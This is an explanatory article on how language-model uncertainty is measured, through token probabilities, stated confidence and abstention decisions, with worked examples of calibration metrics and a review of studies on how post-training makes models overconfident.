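# Token probabilities, stated confidence and decisions: three measures of uncertainty in language models

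## What are the three ways to read a language model's uncertainty?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so readers need another way to judge how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers measure a model's uncertainty in three ways. Token probability is the probability the model computes for each piece of text it might write next. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. Decision-level uncertainty is the uncertainty reflected in what the model does when a mistake has consequences, such as whether it answers at all.

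These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse, and they ask evaluators to state which signal they test. They argue for measuring confidence because two models that are each right 90% of the time differ greatly in usefulness if only one of them gives some warning about the other 10%.

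### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Canberra" may be one token in one model and two ("Can" and "berra") in another. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *z*, its probability is

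$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a constant known as the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising *T* to 2 flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%, and lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 87%, 12% and 2%. The order of the three stays the same throughout.

To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

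Developers first train a model on a very large body of existing text, adjusting it to give a high probability to the token that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant. For example, it may respond to a question by writing more questions. The later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

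A newer method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program replaces the reward model. The program compares a final number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards correct results. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In their ordinary form, none of these stages rewards a model for attaching the right probability to its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction tuning and RLHF make confidence less accurate even where they improve answers.

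### One question, three readings

An example is the multiple-choice question "Which city is the capital of Australia, (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra or (C) Melbourne?" The figures for it below are invented.

To read the token probability, a researcher stops the model just before it writes its answer and looks at the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C". With the scores used above, "B", the option for Canberra, has a probability of 67%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, used lettered options of this kind. Each option then corresponds to a single token, and the prompt lists all the candidates before the model picks one. Free text is much harder to read because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, in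 the Capital Territory". A low probability for any one wording may therefore reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than geography.

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. If "Can" has a probability of 70% and "berra" after it has 99%, "Canberra" has 69%. Because every added token lowers the product, researchers often take the *T*-th root for a string of *T* tokens (here *T* is a length, not a temperature), which gives 83% for "Canberra". The adjusted figure allows comparison between short and long answers, but it is no longer the probability of anything in particular. In reasoning models, a token's probability also depends on the written working that precedes it. Once that working has concluded that the answer is Canberra, a probability of 99% on "B" may reflect little more than that conclusion.

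A user can get a model's stated confidence just by asking how sure it is, and the model writes "90%" or "fairly sure". That reply is a string of tokens drawn from the next-token distribution. Nothing in the mechanism forces the stated number to equal the 67% that the model gave to "B" earlier, so whether the two match has to be tested. Kadavath and colleagues also combined the two measures. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". The method elicits a self-assessment, as with stated confidence, but measures it with a token probability.

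The decision-level reading requires a penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a points game in which a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a number of points announced in the prompt. With a penalty of 3 points, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A single choice places the model only on one side of that threshold, but choices at several penalties narrow the range. If a model answers the Canberra question at a penalty of 3 and abstains at 9, where the threshold is 90%, it has acted like a player whose probability of being right lies between 75% and 90%. This inference holds only if the model is trying to score points. A model that always answers, whatever the penalty, may be very confident or may be ignoring the rules,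 and its choices alone do not show which.

Other studies use bets, tasks the model may turn down, or medical cases in which it can recommend a further test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count hedged wording as behaviour. But a phrase such as "I believe it's Canberra" expresses the model's confidence in words, so it fits better under stated confidence. Decision-level uncertainty then covers only what the model chooses to do.

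*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) took all three readings on the same questions. Models answered multiple-choice questions, and the study recorded the probability on the option letter. In a separate prompt, models rated their confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a labelled scale with ten steps. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice, so a model could not adjust its stated confidence to suit it.

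### Who can see each measure

Anyone who uses a chatbot can ask how confident it is and see whether it answers a question. Token probabilities are available only if the developer provides them, and developers now rarely do so for the strongest commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a study from Cisco, tracked which probabilities programmers can get through each company's programming interface (API). OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, only in some configurations. Google provided probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models.

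The companies' current documentation also shows limits on access to token probabilities. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field for token probabilities as "always empty". Recent Claude models also reject any sampling temperature below 1, so outsiders cannot sharpen the distribution. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compared nine models, only two of which provided token probabilities.

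Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for download, have no such limits. Anyone who runs one can read every probability and the internal activations that produce it. Much of the evidence on token probabilities therefore comes from open-weight models and older commercial ones, and it may not apply to the newest systems.

An outsider can still estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, that answer's estimated probability is 0.7 (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *On Calibration of Large Language Models*). This method needs only the text of the answers and counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as one answer, but it multiplies the compute required by the number of samples.

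### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% confidence isn't evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but thirty wrong out of a hundred would be.

To check calibration, researchers need to know the model's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and whether the answer is right. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence in a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

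Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting bin *m* by its share of the answers, *n<sub>m</sub>*/*N*. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% confidence to another 50, of which 70% are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.10. With one bin for all the answers, average confidence and accuracy are both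 75%, so the ECE is zero.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives 50% to every answer scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.17.

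Discrimination is a separate quality and describes how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

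When a model samples its answers, its confidence can refer either to its chance of answering the question correctly or to whether one particular answer is correct. A model that picks Canberra on 67% of its runs has a 67% chance of answering correctly, but the answer "Canberra" is correct whenever the model gives it. Yang and colleagues call agreement with the chance of answering correctly "capability calibration" and agreement with the correctness of a single answer "response calibration". They show that the expected Brier scores for the two differ by exactly the variance in correctness from run to run. Most research scores confidence against single responses, so confidence that matches the model's chance of answering correctly can score poorly.

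### A worked example with two models

Two imaginary models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives 90% to 50 of its answers, and 40 of those are right. It gives 60% to the other 50, and 30 of those are right. Model B gives 70% to every answer.

Model A is overconfident in its upper group, where its confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 80%, and exactly calibrated in its lower group, where both are 60%. Half the answers have a gap of 0.10 and half have none, so its ECE is 0.05. For the Brier score, each of the 40 right answers in the upper group adds 0.01 and each of the 10 wrong ones adds 0.81, for a total of 8.5. In the lower group, each of the 30 right answers adds 0.16 and each of the 20 wrong ones adds 0.36, for a total of 12. Dividing the combined 20.5 by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

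To compute the AUROC, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 pairs and lower confidence in 300, and the other 1,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

Model B's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

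| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | about 0.62 | 0.5 |

The perfectly calibrated model is the less informative one. Its 70% figure is accurate for the set as a whole but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE has the same weakness, because a model can push it toward zero by always reporting its overall accuracy.

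Model A has a slightly better Brier score than Model B because the score penalizes both faults. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.005 of Model A's 0.205. The other 0.20 is the uncertainty left within its two groups, compared with 0.21 for Model B's single group.

The difference between the models looks larger when wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, and each model answers only when its confidence is above 75%. Model A answers its upper group and scores 40 − 30 = 10 points, despite its overconfidence. Model B's confidence never reaches 75%, so it answers nothing and scores 0. Either model would have lost 20 points by answering all 100 questions.

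### Temperature scaling

Miscalibration is often the easier fault to repair. In temperature scaling, a researcher uses questions with known answers to find the value of *T* in the softmax formula that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes, then applies that value to new questions. Values above 1 correct overconfidence. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* reports that, in the two models that exposed token probabilities, between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99 before correction, and the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.9 to 6.8.

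Dividing all of a model's scores by a single temperature cannot correct every error in its confidence. If Model A's confidences came from raw scores on two-option questions, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower its 90% to the correct 80%, but it would also lower the accurate 60% to 56%. ECE would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02. The AUROC would stay at 0.62, because the upper group would still rank above the lower one. (With three or more options, scaling preserves the order of the options within each question but can slightly change the order of the questions.) No temperature would help Model B, whose confidence is the same on every question.

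This lets us ask whether a poorly calibrated model has lost the information about which answers are right, or still has it but expresses it on a distorted scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

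## When do token probabilities match how often a model is right?

Even without temperature correction, base models' token probabilities match how often they are right on many kinds of question, although their developers trained them only to predict text. How closely they match depends on the form of the question, the accuracy of the training text and how much the model writes before it answers.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

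The training program scores a base model's predictions with the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a passage of *N* tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 100% on the actual token costs nothing, 50% costs 0.69 and 1% costs 4.6. The program then adjusts the model to lower the loss.

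Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose that passages of a certain kind continue with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. A model that gives "yes" 70% has an expected loss of 0.696. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general result that minimizing log loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the distribution in the data.

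Miscalibration increases the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. In the example, being ten percentage points too confident adds 0.023 to the loss per prediction, while being one point too confident adds about 0.0002. Training therefore corrects large errors much more strongly than small ones.

Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration on new material. Image classifiers trained this way, for example, are sometimes badly overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), attributes the difference between these classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises, while classifier developers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss on new images starts rising.

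### Likely text and true claims

Log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 60% of the training passages that begin "Swallowed chewing gum stays in your stomach for" continue with the myth "seven years", and the rest give a correct answer. The model gets its lowest loss by giving "seven years" a probability of 60%. It is then perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, but its most likely continuation is false.

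Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers too often treat these two kinds of probability as one. They cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. People seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow, so written descriptions over-represent other colours.

Their main example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model could reasonably give "heads" several different probabilities. A model that imitates text should match the share of heads in written reports of coin tosses, which may be higher than 60%. A model meant to predict the toss correctly as often as possible should always answer "heads", so its token probability should be 100%. Only a model whose task is to report the coin's chance of landing heads should give "heads" 60%. Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state an event's probability in its answer,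 and that users should not infer it from token probabilities.

The objection is weaker for quiz questions. They have fixed answers, and text that lists quiz questions with answers usually gives the correct ones, so predicting the written answer is nearly the same as predicting the correct one. If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on many such questions, and that answer matches the text 70% of the time, the model is also right about 70% of the time.

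This reasoning fails on questions that the training text usually answers wrongly. Nakkiran and colleagues expected different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, though they did not run it. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers. So a misconception in the training text does not always carry over when a model chooses between listed answers.

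### Calibration on lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The tests included BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration generally improved with model size, and including five solved examples in the prompt also improved it. Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them.

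These results show that a model can weigh listed options against each other, but not that it can judge whether a single answer is correct without comparing it to others. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help.

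The models did better when the prompt showed one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. On BIG-bench answers in this form, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also used the true-or-false format to have a model judge its own free-text answers. They call the probability of the token "True" P(True) and measured it on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths problems and programming tasks.

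Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved the scale of the scores more than how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, because a model already rates the answers it produces as plausible and so has difficulty detecting their mistakes. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions.

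Recent versions use only the probabilities of the two possible replies. Xie and colleagues ask the model "Is this answer correct?" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They tested five post-trained open-weight models. On trivia questions without a source text, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, but expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. The scores ranked answers fairly well but needed correction before they could be used as probabilities.

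P(True) also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared five confidence measures on nine models and found that P(True) had the highest average AUROC. But when they reworded the instructions and kept the question the same, P(True) for GPT-4o ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 on one question. A user who set a threshold of 0.75 could accept or reject the answer depending on a phrase such as "without explanation".

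### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

A model can word the same answer in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and it divides the answer's probability among them. This is called surface-form competition, and it makes confidence harder to read from a free-text answer. P(True) avoids the problem by asking a second question.

Xia and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o. Three responses that named the ovary had length-adjusted probabilities between 0.44 and 0.80, while one that named the fallopian tube had 0.75. Ranking by probability would therefore put the fallopian tube above some wordings of "ovary". P(True) was 1.00 for all three ovary responses and 0.00 for the fallopian tube response.

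The same answer can be worded in many ways, so measuring a model's confidence in it means adding up the probabilities of all responses with that meaning. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers sample many responses at a temperature of 1 and group them by meaning, usually with another language model. The largest group's share of the responses estimates the model's confidence in that answer.

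If 35 of 50 responses say Paris in some form, 10 say Lyon and 5 say Marseille, the confidence in Paris is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues call this share the semantic confidence. Grouping responses by meaning can go wrong. Wagner and Abend ask, for example, where a response such as "probably heads" should go, and other responses may fit no group. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls probability outside the chosen meanings "unexpressed mass".

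Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, starts from the same groups but measures how widely the responses spread across all of them. If group *k* has a share *π<sub>k</sub>*, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every response has the same meaning. For the shares of 70%, 20% and 10% above, it is 0.80. If the other 15 responses had all said Lyon, it would be 0.61, although the confidence in Paris would still be 70%. Semantic entropy can rank questions by uncertainty, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy.

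### Why groups of answers could be calibrated

Training scores individual tokens and never scores a group of answers, so it isn't obvious that a group's share should match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation. They start with a collapsing function *B*, a rule that assigns each possible response to a category. For a question *x*, the model's probability for category *k* is the sum over all responses *z* in that category:

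$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The mathematics works for any choice of *B*, such as grouping by meaning or by first letter. A model may be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another.

Suppose that, on the questions where a base model has 70% semantic confidence, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment on those questions would lower its loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the top answer's probability from 70% to 60%. The wordings within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the loss falls by 0.023 per question, as in the yes-or-no example.

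A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family can lower its loss on new text. Here the family contains every rule that raises or lowers the probability of the top category according to the model's confidence in it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any collapsing function, a model is perfectly calibrated on its top category if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family. If the model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence, an adjustment at that level lowers the loss, but once it is calibrated at every level, any shift raises the loss.

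The theorem holds for all models, but it does not prove that any real model is loss-optimal. The explanation needs two more steps to show that, and both are still conjectures with partial support.

The first conjecture is that once a base model is trained, no adjustment the model could easily learn would reduce its loss by much. Months of training to reduce the loss should already have made any such adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a related but weaker result that Błasiok and colleagues proved in 2024 for a simpler kind of network.

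The second conjecture concerns which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to start by changing the probabilities for the first token. It can do this if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among the categories, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such predictions at every point in the response, a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. The proof shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

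The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer immediately. It does not predict this for models trained to earn rewards, because the argument depends on training with log loss. It also does not predict calibration for chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its working first. On a hard maths problem, the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has done the work.

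### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K has school maths problems.
- OpenMathInstruct-2 has mainly competition-level maths.
- TriviaQA has general trivia.
- SimpleQA has factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models.

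Each prompt asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths questions only, chain-of-thought, and included five solved examples in the same style. The models answered every question 50 times. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE that replaces fixed bins with a moving average.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers. On the competition-level maths questions, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 for short answers and 0.031 for sentences. With chain-of-thought, the error rose to 0.203. The questions were the same, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

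Chain-of-thought made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was often well below 100%. Such a model may be right on nearly every question with a semantic confidence of only 70% or 80%, because semantic confidence measures how often a single attempt reaches the most common answer, while accuracy is scored only on that answer.

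Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B, calibration error on the competition-level questions ranged from 0.126 to 0.947 across the three styles. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so the highest figure also reflects very low accuracy. Among three related Mistral models, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. Preference training no longer rewards a model for matching the distribution of text.

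Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the theory's central condition. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict each model's own distribution of answers on GSM8K from the question alone. Where this prediction was accurate, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. These results support the theory, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one set of questions.

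Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models on the similar task of predicting from a question whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, their largest model separated the new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On a test of filling in missing words, the AUROC was only 0.61 and the predicted probabilities were far too low. A model that has learned to predict its own success on one kind of question can therefore do so poorly on another.

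Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for semantic confidence, and even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Both results can be true because the studies used different measures. Choosing a letter requires a model to connect each answer with its label, and a small model may do this badly even if its free-text answers are calibrated.

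The results also resolve part of Wagner and Abend's objection. On trivia and maths questions, the total probability of an answer's different wordings tracked how often the answer was true. But all four sets of questions have fixed answers, so the results provide little evidence about future events or topics on which most text is wrong.

### Token scores for long reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so sampling 50 responses to every question takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute a confidence score from the token probabilities of a single response. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores on maths problems. The table gives ECE results for two of the five post-trained models it tested, on GSM8K and on GSMHard, a harder set.

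| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 35.0% | 95.8% | 81.0% |
| ECE, average probability of all tokens | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| ECE, geometric mean of all tokens | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| ECE, average probability of final-answer tokens | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| ECE, P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |

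The probability of the final answer is the least useful score here. For Qwen3-8B, this score's ECE equals the share of wrong answers on both sets (4.2% and 19.0%). This happens when a model gives nearly 100% to every final answer, right or wrong, because the reasoning it has already written determines the answer.

Scores that cover the whole response had a lower ECE than final-answer scores for almost every model and set of problems. Ma and colleagues found that average token probability tended to rise during responses that ended in a correct answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. The difference at any one token was small but added up over the response. The geometric mean, which a few very unlikely tokens can pull down sharply, often did better than the ordinary average on GSMHard.

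The low errors on GSM8K are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE figures suggest that the average score was roughly 0.8 on both sets, although accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on the other. The score matched accuracy on GSM8K largely because accuracy happened to be near 80%. A user who didn't already know how hard the problems were could not rely on the score.

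Ma and colleagues got better results on GSMHard with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the probabilities of the final answer change. The method's ECE was 0.152 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.028 for Qwen3-8B. But it needs about five passes through the network and a dropout rate chosen separately for each model and set of problems.

They also fitted corrections to the final-answer scores using problems with known solutions. Fitting on as few as 50 problems reduced the error substantially, but a correction fitted on one dataset didn't always work on another. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSM8K reduced ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

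Length also complicates confidence scores, because several methods score a response by its least confident part, and a longer response has more chances to get a low score. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested DeepConf, a method that averages token confidence over stretches of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 500 maths problems 16 times each. Mallappa then compared right and wrong responses to the same problem to remove the effect of problem difficulty.

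DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.59 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.63 on GSM8K. Ranking responses from shortest to longest gave 0.72 and 0.64. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. The AUROC for average confidence over the whole response also fell to chance.

To find the cause, Mallappa tracked the score within single responses as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500 the score fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values. Confidence drifts slowly up and down as a model writes, and averaging over 2,048 tokens does not smooth out the drift, so the lowest average keeps falling as the response gets longer.

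This does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared responses to different problems. Models tend to write longer working and make more mistakes on harder problems, so a score that reflects difficulty or length can still help separate right answers from wrong ones across a whole test, but it may be of little use for choosing between two attempts at the same problem. Mallappa's result comes from one small model, and only 127 of the 500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

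Other recent methods also need to be checked for effects of response length. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a response by its least probable tokens. Its rankings have a correlation of 0.98 with those from the average log probability of the whole response, and 0.80 with those based on agreement between sampled answers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counts the tokens at which two models give very different predictions, on the hypothesis that unreliable reasoning contains more of them, but a longer response also has more tokens at which the models can disagree.

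In Mallappa's experiment, sampling was the more dependable use of the extra computation. A single response was right 78.6% of the time on MATH500 and 86.2% on GSM8K. A vote among all 16 responses raised accuracy to 92.0% on MATH500 and 91.0% on GSM8K. Discarding the least confident responses before the vote did not consistently improve accuracy.

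## Why does post-training make token probabilities overconfident?

Post-training usually makes a model better at answering questions but worse at estimating its chance of being right. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model had an ECE of 0.007, so its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Post-training raised the ECE about tenfold, to 0.074.

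A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models on three different tests by setting the temperature to 2.5, which turns a probability of 99% on one of two options into 86%. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount everywhere rather than scrambling them. Earlier work on gender bias had suggested the same, since RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a low temperature.

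Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Whether this happens depends on how each stage of post-training changes the probabilities, and researchers disagree about which stage harms calibration.

### Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning?

Instruction tuning keeps the log loss of base training and changes only the text the model learns from, while reinforcement learning replaces the log loss with a reward. If base models are calibrated because of the log loss, as Nakkiran and colleagues argue, we would expect reinforcement learning to cause most of the loss of calibration.

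Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA-7B, an open-weight base model, on one of two sets of example responses. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 starting tasks, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on the names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

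Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on all three, and more passes through the examples worsened it further. On MMLU, a first pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later passes reversed the gain. Alpaca did the most harm, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that its examples are too similar. When they ran RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model, they saw no significant further decline.

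This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA also limited the damage to calibration when they used it for instruction tuning, where extra passes over the data often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. LoRA may therefore explain why RLHF had little effect. The model had also lost much of its calibration before RLHF began.

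Xie and colleagues argue instead that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers with the log loss) produces calibrated confidence, and that methods which optimize a reward or a preference make models overconfident. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes poor calibration to training on preferences, and reports it in several models after such training.

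Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for different kinds of training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. The only target was the letter of the correct option, so the log loss applied to the same token whose probability they later measured. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.060 on new questions of the same kind, and from 0.072 to 0.043 on a different set of questions.

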